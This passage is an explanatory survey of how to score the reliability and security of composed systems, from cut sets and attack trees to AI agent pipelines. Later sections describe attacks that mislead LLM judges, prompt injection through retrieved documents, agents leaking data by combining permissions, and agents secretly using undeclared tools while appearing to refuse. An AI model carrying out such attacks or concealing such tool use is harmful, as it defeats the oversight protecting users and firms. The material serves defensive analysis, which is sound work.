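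Unless it always works or always fails, a monotone system of independent components is at least as reliable as the same components in series and at most as reliable as the same components in parallel. This is because the system works on any demand where every component works and fails on any demand where every component fails. The assistant's reliability of 0.921 lies between the values for its four blocks in series (0.645) and in parallel (0.99999).

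This range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but it can rule out some bad ones. Multiplying the scores of the four main components (the two retrievers, the generator and the formatter) gives 0.62. That is lower than the assistant could score even if it needed both retrievers, because the product also leaves out the repairs.

### How the simple scores compare

The weakest-link score of the four main components is 0.80 and their average is 0.89. The average is only three percentage points below the calculated reliability, which might seem to recommend it. Lowering one component's reliability by 0.40 shows that the agreement is an accident:

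| | Weakest-link score | Average score | Plain product | Calculated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as described | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.921 |
| Semantic retriever at 0.40 instead of 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.864 |
| Formatter at 0.59 instead of 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.549 |

The average falls to 0.79 in both cases, but it is now seven points too low for the assistant with the poor retriever and 24 points too high for the one with the poor formatter. Leaving out the links in series makes the average too high, and leaving out the backup and the repairs makes it too low. In the original assistant, these errors happened to almost cancel.

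The weakest-link score and the plain product both rank the two damaged assistants in the wrong order. They give a lower score to the assistant whose poor retriever has a backup than to the one whose somewhat better formatter has none.

### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a group of components whose joint failure makes the system fail. It is minimal if the system could survive the failure of any smaller group within it. The assistant has three minimal cut sets:

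- both retrievers
- the generator with its validator
- the formatter

The two retrievers and the formatter together also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, since the formatter's failure would be enough.

For a larger system, an engineer can find the cut sets from the fault tree. Lundteigen describes the MOCUS procedure, which starts from the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs. It puts the inputs of an OR gate on separate lines and the inputs of an AND gate on the same line. When only basic causes are left, each line is a cut set. The engineer then deletes every line that contains all the entries of a shorter one.

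The list of minimal cut sets can show how little a backup protects. Lundteigen's example is a sprinkler system with two water pumps that run on the same engine. It has six minimal cut sets, and five are single events: a failure of the valve, the engine, the pressure sensor or the pressure controller, or a shared fault that stops both pumps. The sixth is the separate failure of both pumps. The second pump therefore protects the system if one pump breaks down, but not against any of the five single events.

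Minimal cut sets also give a weakest-link rule that is correct for mixed systems. Huseby and Dahl's *Association and bounds for the system reliability* shows that a monotone system is never more reliable than its weakest minimal cut set. The reliability of a cut set is the probability that at least one of its components works. In the assistant, this is 0.97 for the pair of retrievers, 0.959 for the generator with its validator and 0.99 for the formatter, so the assistant's reliability can't exceed 0.959. The semantic retriever's 0.80 does not cap the assistant's reliability, because that retriever is not a cut set by itself.

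The calculation so far assumes that the generator gets the right report whenever either retriever finds it. In practice, a merger has to compare the two sets of results and decide what to pass on. Suppose it does this correctly 97 percent of the time. Everything from the retrievers passes through the merger, so it is a minimal cut set of one component, and the ordinary weakest-link limit applies. If the merger worked only 70 percent of the time, the assistant's reliability could be no higher than 0.70.

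Like the weakest-link limit for a chain, this limit doesn't require independence, but the limit for a pair is less certain. If the retrievers tend to fail on the same questions, the chance that at least one of them works is below 97 percent.

### Adding shared causes

An engineer can represent a shared cause as another block in series with the backup it defeats. Suppose half of the keyword retriever's failures have a cause that also defeats the semantic retriever, such as a report filed under the wrong year. Out of 1,000 questions, the keyword retriever fails on 150 and the semantic retriever on 200, including 75 on which both fail because of the shared cause. On the other 925 questions, the keyword retriever fails 75 times and the semantic retriever 125 times. If these failures are independent, both retrievers fail on about 10 of the 925 questions (75 × 125 / 925).

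Both retrievers therefore fail on about 85 questions instead of 30. The reliability of retrieval drops from 0.97 to 0.915, and that of the assistant from 0.921 to 0.868. Including the merger lowers it to 0.842. The assistant now has five minimal cut sets:

| Minimal cut set | Failure probability | Assistant's reliability without this failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause that defeats both retrievers | 7.5% | 0.911 |
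| Generator with validator | 4.1% | 0.879 |
| Merger | 3.0% | 0.868 |
| Both retrievers, for separate reasons | 1.1% | 0.852 |
| Formatter | 1.0% | 0.851 |

The 1.1 percent refers to the questions that the shared cause doesn't affect. Subtracting each failure probability from one and multiplying the results gives 0.842. This is exact because no component appears in two of the cut sets. If some did, as in the two-out-of-three vote, the result would be slightly too low, assuming the components are independent. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that it can never be too high under that assumption.

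Based on the table, eliminating the shared cause of failure would add almost seven percentage points to the assistant's reliability, while eliminating all the failures specific to the semantic retriever would add only about one. A developer who relied on the weakest-link score would work on the retriever first, and could not tell from the component scores that the shared cause exists.

Shared causes of failure make backups less reliable but chains more reliable. Huseby and Dahl point out that wrongly assuming independence in a mixed system could therefore make the estimate too high or too low. For example, if the two retrievers are independent, they both fail on 30 questions in 1,000. If the generator would have got all 30 wrong anyway, the assistant's reliability would be 0.949 instead of 0.921.

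Huseby and Dahl also give a lower limit for components that tend to work and fail together. The engineer finds every minimal path, a set of components just large enough to make the system work, and multiplies the reliabilities along each one. The system is at least as reliable as the best path. Leaving out the merger, the assistant's best path is the keyword retriever, the generator with its validator, and the formatter, with a reliability of 0.807. The assistant's reliability is therefore between 0.807 and 0.959 under any dependence of this kind.

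### Uncertain component scores

The component scores behind a calculated reliability of 0.921 are estimates, so the figure is less precise than it looks. Lundteigen recommends giving a range for a failure rate as well as its average, and updating both as new data arrive. The next step is to work out how those ranges affect the reliability of the whole system.

Suppose the developer tested each block on 200 questions. The standard error of a score p from n tests, which measures how much it would typically vary from one set of questions to another, is √(p(1 − p)/n). How much that matters depends on how strongly the system responds to the block. This sensitivity is the system's reliability with the block working minus its reliability with the block failed, which is Birnbaum's measure of importance. Multiplying the sensitivity by the standard error gives the uncertainty that the block contributes:

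| Block | Score | Standard error | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword retriever | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Semantic retriever | 0.80 | 0.028 | 0.14 | 0.004 |
| Generator with validator | 0.959 | 0.014 | 0.96 | 0.013 |
| Formatter | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.93 | 0.007 |

If the four estimates are independent, the system's standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, or about 0.016. The usual 95 percent range extends two standard errors in each direction, from about 0.89 to 0.95. The retrievers have the least certain scores but contribute the least uncertainty, because each has a backup. To narrow the range, the developer should first test the generator and its validator on more questions.

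This shortcut works less well when scores are close to 1 or come from few tests. The developer can then use a simulation, in which a computer draws a plausible value for every score, choosing values that fit the test results better more often, and calculates the system's reliability from them. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results gives the range. Scores that are based on the same evidence should rise and fall together in the draws. If she estimated both retrievers' scores from the same 200 questions, an unusually easy set would have made both scores too high.

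A quicker check is to calculate the result twice, first with the low end of every range and then with the high end. In a monotone system, any other values within the ranges give a result between these two. For the assistant, the two results are about 0.86 and 0.97. This range is wider than the other one because it allows for bad luck in all four tests at once.

These ranges don't account for mistakes in the diagram or in the assumption of independence. If the developer doesn't know what share of the keyword retriever's failures also make the semantic retriever fail, the assistant's reliability could be from 0.807, if all do, to 0.921, if none do. That range is about twice as wide as the one from the standard errors, and testing the retrievers separately on more questions would not narrow it. She needs to test both on the same questions and count how often they fail together. In 200 questions,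 she should expect about 6 joint failures if the retrievers are independent and about 17 if half of the keyword retriever's failures are shared.

### Checking the calculation against the whole system

The developer should also test the complete assistant on questions that she did not use to score the components. Suppose she calculated a reliability of 0.921, but the assistant answers 870 of 1,000 new questions correctly. The standard error is about 0.011 for the trial and 0.016 for the calculation, which combine to about 0.019 (the square root of the sum of their squares). The gap of 0.051 is more than two and a half times the combined standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

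To find the cause, she can sort the 130 failures by minimal cut set. If the logs show that both retrievers failed on 85 questions instead of the expected 30, the retrievers are not independent. Failures that fit none of the cut sets would suggest that the diagram leaves something out, perhaps a handoff.

She should sort the failures even if the total agrees with the calculation, because two errors in the calculation can cancel out. For example, the retrievers might fail together more often than she assumed, while the generator does better on employees' real questions than on her test questions. The total would look right until she replaced one of these components. The calculation's main advantage over the trial is that it can predict the effect of such a replacement, but the prediction is reliable only if each block's figure is right.

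### Choosing a chain by its worst loss

Sometimes a developer has to choose among several possible chains. In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) represent the choices as a graph in which each connection is an agent and each route from start to finish is a chain that can do the task. In one example, a drone has to fly from one room to another through one of two intermediate rooms, and a different agent controls each leg of the flight.

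They give each agent a loss on each run, which measures how badly it violated a requirement such as safety, privacy or fairness, instead of scoring it as simply working or failing. The drone's loss is higher the closer it comes to an obstacle. The loss of the whole chain is the largest loss of any agent in it. This weakest-link score is exact for a single run. For example, the drone's closest approach on the whole flight is its closest approach on the worst leg.

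Shabadi and Alur look for the chain with the lowest "value-at-risk". If the developer tolerates a 10 percent risk, this is the level that the chain's largest loss does not exceed on 90 percent of runs. They also consider the average loss in the worst 10 percent of runs, because two chains with the same value-at-risk can differ in how bad their worst runs are.

Testing every route through a large graph would take too long. Ten stages with three choices each give 59,049 routes. Shabadi and Alur instead divide the tolerated risk among the agents. Suppose the first agent keeps the drone at least 50 centimetres from obstacles on 98 percent of runs, and the second does so on 92 percent. In the worst case, the two agents fail on different runs, and the drone comes too close on 2 + 8 = 10 percent of them. The chain therefore meets the 50-centimetre limit on at least 90 percent of runs. The same reasoning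 gives the lower limit on a series chain.

The chain's guarantee depends on how the risk is divided among the agents. If each agent were allowed a 5 percent risk, the second agent's guarantee might be only 40 centimetres, and the chain's guarantee would then drop to 40 as well. The algorithm therefore splits the total risk into small portions and tries different ways of allocating them. It moves through the graph one point at a time. For each point and each amount of risk used so far, it keeps only the best route it has found, so the work grows much more slowly than the number of routes. It also tests each agent on the outputs of the agents before it, because an agent may do worse from an awkward starting position.

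Adding the risks is slightly too cautious when the agents' losses are independent. If two such agents each exceed a limit on 5 percent of runs, both stay within it on 90.25 percent of runs (0.95²), whereas adding the risks gives 90 percent. Shabadi and Alur prove that, with enough samples and small enough portions, the excess caution is at most half the square of the tolerated risk. For a tolerated risk of 10 percent, this is half a percentage point.

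Researchers tested the method on simulated navigation, robot-arm and box-carrying tasks, with agents that had learned by trial and error. It chose the same route as an exhaustive search in every task. The researchers then ran the chosen chains 10,000 more times and counted how often the losses stayed within the calculated limit. That frequency was never more than a couple of percentage points from the target. In a task with eight agents in a row, the algorithm gave one agent 23 percent of the total risk and another none, so an equal split would have been a poor guess.

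Shabadi and Alur argue that independence is a fair assumption because the losses measure how agents behave rather than whether they succeed at the task. This argument is unconvincing for language models. In another of their examples, one agent collects a country's literacy rates, a second writes a program to plot them, and the loss is the amount of invented information. If the country publishes few figures, both agents might invent some. The method would still give a valid limit, apart from sampling error, because adding the risks doesn't require independence. But the limit could be much too cautious, and the algorithm might then choose the wrong route. With artificial losses, the estimates stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but failed when the losses were perfectly correlated.

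None of the tests used language models, whose losses are harder to measure. A program can calculate a drone's distance from a wall, but scoring invented information may require people or another language model as a judge. Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that such judgements can be expensive and noisy. Errors in these judgements would also affect the choice of route, because the algorithm can't distinguish an agent that rarely invents information from one whose inventions the judge rarely notices.

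## What changes when an attacker causes the failures?

A reliability of 0.9999 means that a component fails on one demand in 10,000 when the demands resemble those in its tests. If a failure is repeatable, an attacker who knows which demand causes it can send that demand every time, and the component will fail every time. The 0.9999 figure depended on the mix of demands as much as on the component, and the attacker now controls that mix.

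If an attacker doesn't know which demand the component fails on and draws demands at random, he has a 63 percent chance of causing a failure within 10,000 attempts and a 99 percent chance within 50,000. The component's security therefore depends on how much time or money each attempt takes, and on whether he has a better way to search than guessing.

Tests that include attacks can be misleading too. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) distinguishes the average success rate of a fixed set of attacks from the success rate of an attacker who picks the best attack for each input. Suppose a tester has ten attacks, and each works on a different tenth of all inputs. The average success rate is 10 percent, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each input succeeds every time.

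Backups can lose their value in the same way. If two retrievers each miss the right report on 1 percent of questions, and their failures are independent, both miss it on 0.01 percent. Ordinary users will rarely ask one of those questions, but an attacker needs to find only one to make both retrievers fail.

The probability that a component has no faults at all still applies under attack, because it doesn't depend on who chooses the demands. Littlewood and Rushby used this kind of probability for their simple checker. In the expense-payment example, the limit of 1 overpayment in 100,000 claims relied partly on the model rarely attempting one. If an attacker can make the model attempt overpayments at will, only the code protects the firm, and the limit rises to 1 in 100.

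### The cheapest way in

Security engineers often ask what an attack costs instead of how often a component fails. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it below, much like a fault tree. The attacker pays only for the cheapest option at an OR gate, but for every step at an AND gate.

Suppose a system has three entry points, which would take an attacker 10, 50 and 200 hours to break through. He needs only one, so he chooses the easiest and spends 10 hours. The average, about 87 hours, is how long he would expect to spend if he chose an entry point at random. If he had to break through all three in sequence, he would spend 260 hours.

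The weakest-link score is exactly right for alternative entry points. Raising the time needed to breach the strongest entry point from 200 hours to 2,000 raises the average to 687 hours but makes no difference to the attacker. Strengthening the weakest one helps only until another becomes easier to breach. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack then costs only $60,000, presumably for hiring thugs to make threats.

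Schneier also applied the method to PGP, a program for encrypting email. An attacker could record what users typed more easily than break the encryption, but users worried about the length of their keys. Schneier compared a longer key to one enormous stake in the ground, which attackers can walk around.

If the scores are probabilities instead of costs, the right scoring rule depends on what the attacker does. Suppose the three entry points withstand 90, 95 and 99 percent of attempts:

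| What the attacker does | Chance that the system holds | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tries one entry point at random | 0.947 | Average score |
| Tries the weakest one once | 0.90 | Weakest-link score |
| Tries each one once, independently | 0.846 | Product rule |
| Tries the weakest one ten times, independently | 0.35 | None of the three |

Other properties of an attack combine differently. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, give rules for cost, skill and damage, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, include one for the probability of success:

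| Property | Alternative attacks | Steps that are all necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Lowest | Sum |
| Lowest skill needed | Lowest | Highest |
| Highest probability of success | Highest | Product |
| Greatest damage | Highest | Sum |

A second layer of defence therefore makes an attack take more work but may not require a more skilled attacker. A competent student who can break each of two layers can break both, given more time. Whether the extra layer helps depends on who is likely to attack, which is why Schneier wanted engineers to study their attackers as well as their systems.

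### Layers that fall to the same technique

The costs of breaking several layers can be added only if each layer takes separate work to break. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example that fits two layers of defence. An attacker can break the first layer with technique A, which costs 3, or technique B, which costs 2. He can break the second with technique B or with technique C, which costs 4. Once he has technique B he can use it on both layers, much as a common-cause failure disables several components, so the total cost is 2 and the second layer adds nothing. Adding the lowest cost for each layer would count technique B twice and give 4.

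The mistake comes from calculating each layer separately, which counts technique B twice. Required skill doesn't have this problem, because the higher of two equal skill levels is the same level. For costs, the engineer has to track which techniques the layers share. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that even finding the smallest successful attack in such a diagram is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large diagram. Their algorithm can also be slow in the worst case, though they expect it to be efficient in practice.

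Language models share many weaknesses of this kind. Maloyan developed a program that searches for text to mislead a model judging other models' answers. The attacks succeeded up to 73.8 percent of the time, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable. Attacks developed against one open model worked on another up to 62.6 percent of the time. At that rate, a second open model would stop only about 37 percent of the attacks that beat the first.

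Attacks succeeded 19.3 percent of the time against a committee of seven different models, compared with 73.8 percent against Gemma alone. Majority voting can't explain this by itself. If seven independent models were each as vulnerable as Gemma, attacks would mislead the majority about 92 percent of the time. The other members must have been harder to mislead on average, and a developer might have gained much of the same protection by replacing Gemma with one of them. This comparison doesn't show whether the committee was better than its most resistant member.

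### Who should make the effort?

When different companies run the components of a system, its security depends on each company's effort. Economists study this as a problem of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists usually took the amount of a public good to be the sum of everyone's contributions. He added two cases, in which only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts.

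Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these cases to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. Total effort matters if a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. The weakest link matters if attackers will climb the wall at its lowest point. The best shot matters if the city has several walls and only the highest one counts.

Suppose two companies each gain 20 if their joint system works. A unit of effort costs the first company 1 and the second 4. Suppose also that x units of effective effort leave a failure probability of e⁻ˣ. A company that considers only its own gain stops when another unit would cost more than it brings in, which happens when

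20 × e⁻ˣ = cost of one unit

Acting alone, the first company would therefore accept a failure probability of 1/20, or 5 percent, and the second would accept 4/20, or 20 percent. If they planned together, they would count the full gain of 40. With total effort or best shot, only the cheaper company needs to work, so they would aim for a failure probability of 1/40, or 2.5 percent. In the weakest-link case both have to work, at a combined cost of 5 per unit, so they would aim for 5/40, or 12.5 percent.

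| What counts | Failure probability if each company suits itself | Failure probability if they plan together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 5% | 2.5% |
| Weakest link | 20% | 12.5% |
| Best shot | 5% | 2.5% |

How the companies should divide the spending depends on the case. In the weakest-link case, the first company gains nothing by exceeding the second company's effort, so it would do better to help pay for the second company's work. In the total-effort case, the company that can do the work most cheaply should do all of it. The same is true in the best-shot case, where any effort by the other company is wasted.

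Varian also found that adding companies with different costs tends to make a total-effort system more reliable, because one with lower costs may join. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the company with the highest costs sets the level of effort for everyone. A developer who connects many suppliers' tools to one agent has a weakest-link system if an attacker can enter through any of them.

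One advantage of the weakest-link case is that nobody can leave the work to others without lowering the security of the whole system. Hirshleifer calculated that the shortfall in effort would be smallest with weakest link, larger with total effort, and largest with best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

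Varian also suggests different legal rules for these cases. With total effort, he would fine the company that can prevent failures most cheaply and set the fine equal to the others' losses. In the weakest-link case, he favours a standard of care, with liability only for companies that fall below it.

In these calculations nobody is trying to make the system fail. Varian adds an attacker in a short final section, where success depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If defence costs little compared with what the defender stands to lose, the attacker gives up. If the attacker has a lower ratio of cost to gain than the defender, the defender must make the maximum effort.

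Varian's exact solution for the attacker doesn't follow from his assumptions. He assumes each extra unit of defence helps less than the one before, so each extra unit of attack does more damage than the one before. An attacker would then either stay away or attack with full force, but Varian has him choose a level in between. He is still right that the effort needed to protect a component depends on what an attacker could gain by breaking it. For example, the same retriever needs more protection in a system that makes payments than in one that answers questions about holidays.

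### Chains of agents under attack

Maloyan also gives a formula for a chain of d language-model agents, where each agent passes its output to the next. If each agent returns a wrong result under attack with probability V, the chain does so with probability

1 − (1 − V)ᵈ

With V at 0.1, a chain of five agents fails under attack 41 percent of the time, and a chain of ten fails 65 percent of the time. These figures come from applying Lusser's law to attacks. The calculation assumes that the agents err independently, are equally vulnerable, and never correct an earlier agent's error. If corrections are possible, the formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The formula is derived from these assumptions, so it is not evidence about how real chains behave.

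The assumption that the agents fail independently is the hardest to defend. As in any series chain, the failure rate for the five agents together could be anywhere from 10 percent, if any text that misleads one agent misleads them all, to 50 percent, if no text misleads more than one. Maloyan acknowledges that models from the same family often share biases, and calls the formula a coarse limit.

Measuring V incorrectly may cause a larger error. If a tester measured V with a fixed set of attacks, an attacker who adapts to each agent will succeed more often than the test attacks did. In the example of the ten attacks, V would be 0.1 in the test and 1 in use, so the chain would always fail.

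Another of Maloyan's results seems to suggest the opposite. If every component is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, a chain is at least as resistant to small changes in its input as its first component. When the first component gives the same output for the original and the altered input, all later components do too. A developer can therefore protect a chain against altered questions by making the first component robust. But this doesn't protect against text that enters later, such as in a document the retriever fetches.

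### Components that are secure only when separate

A weakest-link score can be far too high when the danger comes from the connection between components. Suppose one program hides a firm's travel total by adding a secret random number to it and publishes the result. The random number comes from a large range, and sums that exceed the range wrap round to its beginning, so the result alone reveals nothing about the total. A second program publishes the random numbers it generates so that auditors can check them, and these alone also reveal nothing about the firm. But if both programs use the same random number, anyone can subtract it from the published result to find the total.

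Each program on its own reveals nothing about the secret, so the weakest-link score, the average and the product are all 1, yet the combined system reveals the secret completely. The handoffs work as intended here, unlike in the handoff failures described earlier, which could also make a chain less reliable than its component scores implied.

Agents' access permissions can create the same problem. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but can't send anything outside the firm, and another can send email but can't read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but if they can exchange messages, an attacker who influences either one may be able to use both to leak a file. Testing the agents separately would not reveal this risk.

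Connecting components can also magnify small changes. Maloyan assumes a limit on how much a retriever and a language model can each enlarge a change in their input. If the retriever can triple a change in the question, and the model can double a change in the documents, the effect through the documents can be six times the original change. The model also reads the question directly. If this adds up to one more times the original change, the answer can change by up to seven times as much as the question, although no single limit is above three.

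Developers usually can't calculate these limits for neural networks, so they have to estimate them from a sample of pairs of similar inputs. The largest effect in the sample may be smaller than the largest possible effect, and an attacker will look for inputs that the sample missed.

### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

One response is to track where data comes from. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba proposed rules for integrity labels, which record how far a system should trust a piece of data. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program that reads data with a lower label than its own drops to that label, so anything it writes afterwards is no more trusted than the least trusted input it has read.

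This is a weakest-link rule, and the minimum is the right choice here because the label records whether an untrusted person could have influenced the output, not how often the output is correct. If the travel assistant reads nine reports from the firm's own accounts and one file from an unknown sender, an average label would still be high, even though the unknown sender may have influenced the whole answer. For secrecy, the rule takes the maximum instead, so an output is as secret as its most secret input.

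The drawback is that labels can only fall. After the assistant has read one untrusted file, a strict system would block every payment, even if the file was harmless. Designers therefore allow endorsement, which raises the label of data that has passed a check. For example, a short program might accept only a whole number between 0 and 100,000 from the untrusted file. The number could still be wrong, but it can't contain instructions to the assistant.

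Suppose an agent without such controls completes 90 of 100 tasks, and 30 of those 90 require it to act after reading untrusted text. A strict rule would block those 30, leaving 60. If 20 of the blocked tasks need only a number or a date from the text, endorsement raises the total to 80. The other 10 need free text, which a simple program can't check. A language model used as the endorser would wrongly accept some text, as a validator does, and an attacker would look for text that it wrongly accepts.

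Recent designs apply this kind of tracking to AI agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes one called CaMeL as separating planning from data processing. An interpreter, a program that carries out the plan, tracks which values depend on which others and checks the rules whenever the agent calls a tool. In the travel assistant, such a design could settle the steps from the employee's question before any component reads a report. Text hidden in a report could then change the total but couldn't add a step that sends the report to a stranger. An extension called multi-CaMeL keeps instructions and data in separate channels when agents pass work to one another.

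Tracking how data flows through an agent doesn't stop every leak. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) shows that an agent's planner, the part that chooses the next tool, can block direct flows of secret data but can't stop an observer from inferring secrets from its choices. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential list of planned layoffs and books a meeting room only if a certain department is on it. The list never leaves the system, but anyone who sees the booking can guess that the department is on it. To prevent such leaks, the agent would have to stop using tools whose effects outsiders might see once it had made any tool call that might read secret data. The paper rejects that rule as too restrictive for practical use.

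Maloyan measured a set of defences for agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The defences include labelling the origin of data, limiting which tools an agent can call in a session, and running the agent's code in isolation. Across 847 test scenarios, they reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7 to 12.4 percent. That average weights every scenario equally, but an attacker would concentrate on the scenarios where the defences still fail.

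## Which scoring rules are used in practice, and how well do they work?

The product rule needs probabilities, but many component scores are levels or ratings. A security level of 3 or a rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't measure how often a component works. The product of such numbers has no clear meaning, since two components at level 2 don't make a system at level 4.

Averaging levels is also doubtful because it assumes that the steps between them are equal. Suppose system A has one component at level 1 and one at level 4, while both components of system B are at level 2. A has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. If the same four levels were numbered 1, 5, 6 and 7 instead, A would average 4 and B would average 5. B has the higher minimum under both numberings, because the minimum depends only on the order of the levels. Using the minimum still assumes that each level means the same thing for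 every component.

### From the minimum to the average

Several rules lie between the weakest-link score and the average. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. The harmonic mean is two divided by the sum of 1/a and 1/b, where a and b are the scores. The table applies each rule to a strong score of 0.95 and a weak one of 0.15, and then lowers the strong score to 0.50:

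| Rule | 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.50 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Geometric mean | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.325 |

The rules differ in how far a strong component can make up for a weak one. With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in one score cancels a loss of 0.1 in the other. With the geometric mean, doubling one score cancels halving the other. The harmonic mean of two scores is never more than twice the lower one, so if the lower score is 0.15, it can't exceed 0.30. With the minimum, raising the higher score has no effect. If one score is 0.95 and the other falls to zero, the arithmetic mean is still 0.475, while the other three are zero.

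The geometric mean ranks systems with the same number of components in the same order as the product does. It removes the effect of length, which is a drawback in a series chain. For example, the earlier chain of twenty components at 0.98 would score 0.98 instead of 0.67.

### Levels in safety and security standards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. According to Lundteigen, the two main measures behind the levels are the average probability of failure on demand and the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For functions that rarely have to act, SIL 1 means a failure probability between 1 and 10 percent on each demand, SIL 2 means 0.1 to 1 percent, and each further level is ten times stricter.

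The standard also caps the level a designer may claim based on how the hardware is arranged. For elements in series, the cap is the lowest level among them. For parallel channels, it is the highest level among them plus one for each hardware fault the arrangement can survive. For example, if a SIL 2 channel and a SIL 1 channel can each do the job alone, the pair can claim up to SIL 3. The rule for design and software mistakes is stricter. Two sufficiently independent elements can count as one level higher than either, but adding more elements doesn't raise the level further.

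The failure probability still has to be calculated alongside these caps. A sensor, a logic unit and a valve that each fail on 0.5 percent of demands are all within the SIL 2 range, but in series they fail on about 1.5 percent of demands, which is only SIL 1. IEC 61508 thus uses the weakest link as an upper limit on the system's SIL and the sum of the failure probabilities as the estimate, consistent with the mathematics of a series chain.

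ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, assigns safety requirements levels from A to D, with D the strictest. A designer can split a level D requirement between two elements, for example by developing both to level B, or one to C and the other to A. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and the designer must analyse what could make them fail together. The split does not change the target for random hardware failures. If one element could interfere with the other, for instance through a shared processor, both need the highest level that applies to either. Two language models that read the same scan would have difficulty meeting the independence condition.

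FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, uses weakest-link scoring. Testing laboratories assess a module in eleven areas, such as authentication, physical security and self-tests. The module's overall level, from 1 to 4, is its lowest level in any rated area, so a module with level 3 everywhere except level 2 in physical security is rated level 2 overall. This makes sense if an attacker can choose which area to attack.

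The Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard uses a weighted average. It runs automated checks on an open-source project, scores each from 0 to 10, and weights them by risk: 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high-risk ones, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. One critical check looks for automation scripts that could let an outsider run code in the project's build system. A project that scored 0 on that check and 10 on eight high-risk checks would average 8.6. The average is a reasonable way to find generally neglected projects, but a firm deciding whether to depend on this one would need to know that it scored 0 on the critical check.

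### Trust scores for AI agents

People have proposed all of these approaches for AI agents, mostly with little evidence. Some developers suggest attaching several scores to each result, such as how fresh its data are and how capable the model was. For each type of score, an output gets the lowest value among its inputs, much as with integrity labels, and every later component sets its own thresholds. Suppose a strong model reads an old copy of the firm's expense records, so its result scores 0.9 for capability and 0.2 for freshness. A component that describes the format of the records could use the result, but one that pays claims should reject it. Averaging the scores to 0.55 would not give either component the information it needs to decide.

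This design preserves information that a single score loses, but taking the minimum ignores how errors can accumulate across components. A result that passes through ten models, each scoring 0.9 for capability, still scores 0.9, whereas the product rule would give 0.35 if the scores were independent probabilities. The design is supported by reasoning, not by tests against observed failures.

In *Harmonic Mean Aggregation for AI Security Assessment* (2026), the company Varyon proposes using the harmonic mean to combine an agent's scores, from 0 to 100, for resisting hostile instructions, manipulation by other agents, corrupted data and overload, and for recovering quickly. The proposal is based on the idea that a system with nine excellent defences and one catastrophic weakness is insecure. But the harmonic mean of nine scores of 95 and one of 15 is 62. The harmonic mean can be as high as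 the lowest score multiplied by the number of scores, so each additional strong defence makes the weak one less visible. Varyon's own example understates this problem because it miscalculates the harmonic mean of 95, 15, 85, 90 and 80 as about 33 instead of 44.

Varyon reports a test on 200 simulated agents in which the harmonic mean had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how well the agents survived attacks, compared with 0.74 for the geometric mean and 0.61 for the arithmetic mean. It reports no result for the minimum, the rule that its argument about attackers most directly supports. The results also depend on how the simulation produces failures, so they are weak evidence about real agents.

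A third proposal uses a veto. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a program that checks whether an agent stays within the abilities it advertises. To test a weather agent, for example, it sends questions about current weather, unrelated requests, and near misses such as a question about last winter's snowfall. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1, and a log shows which tools the agent used. If the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, AgentTrust halves the score for that request. If the agent ever used an undeclared tool, the entire trust score becomes zero.

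The veto can catch an agent that politely refuses a request after secretly using a forbidden tool, which an average of its replies would miss. But a longer test makes a zero more likely. An agent that uses an undeclared tool on 1 percent of requests, independently, has an 18 percent chance of a zero in a test of 20 requests and an 87 percent chance in one of 200. The score also leaves out tool failures, so an agent whose weather service is often down could still get a perfect score. Red Hat does not report comparing the scores with observed failures, and acknowledges that the judging model may share the agent's weaknesses.

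### Choosing a solution from its step scores

Researchers can compare AI scoring rules more directly on mathematical reasoning tasks. A language model writes several step-by-step solutions to a problem, and a second model, called a process reward model, scores each step. A rule combines the step scores into one score per solution, and the system returns the answer from the best-scoring solution. Researchers can change only the rule and count the correct answers each one produces.

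*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues, compared the product of a solution's step scores with their minimum. A scorer trained on human-labelled steps estimated the probability that each step was good. When selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem, the product led to the right answer 78.2 percent of the time and the minimum 77.6 percent. When the researchers counted neutral steps as bad, the order reversed, with 77.4 percent for the product and 77.8 percent for the minimum. They called the differences minor and kept the product. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) then adopted the minimum, citing Lightman and colleagues.

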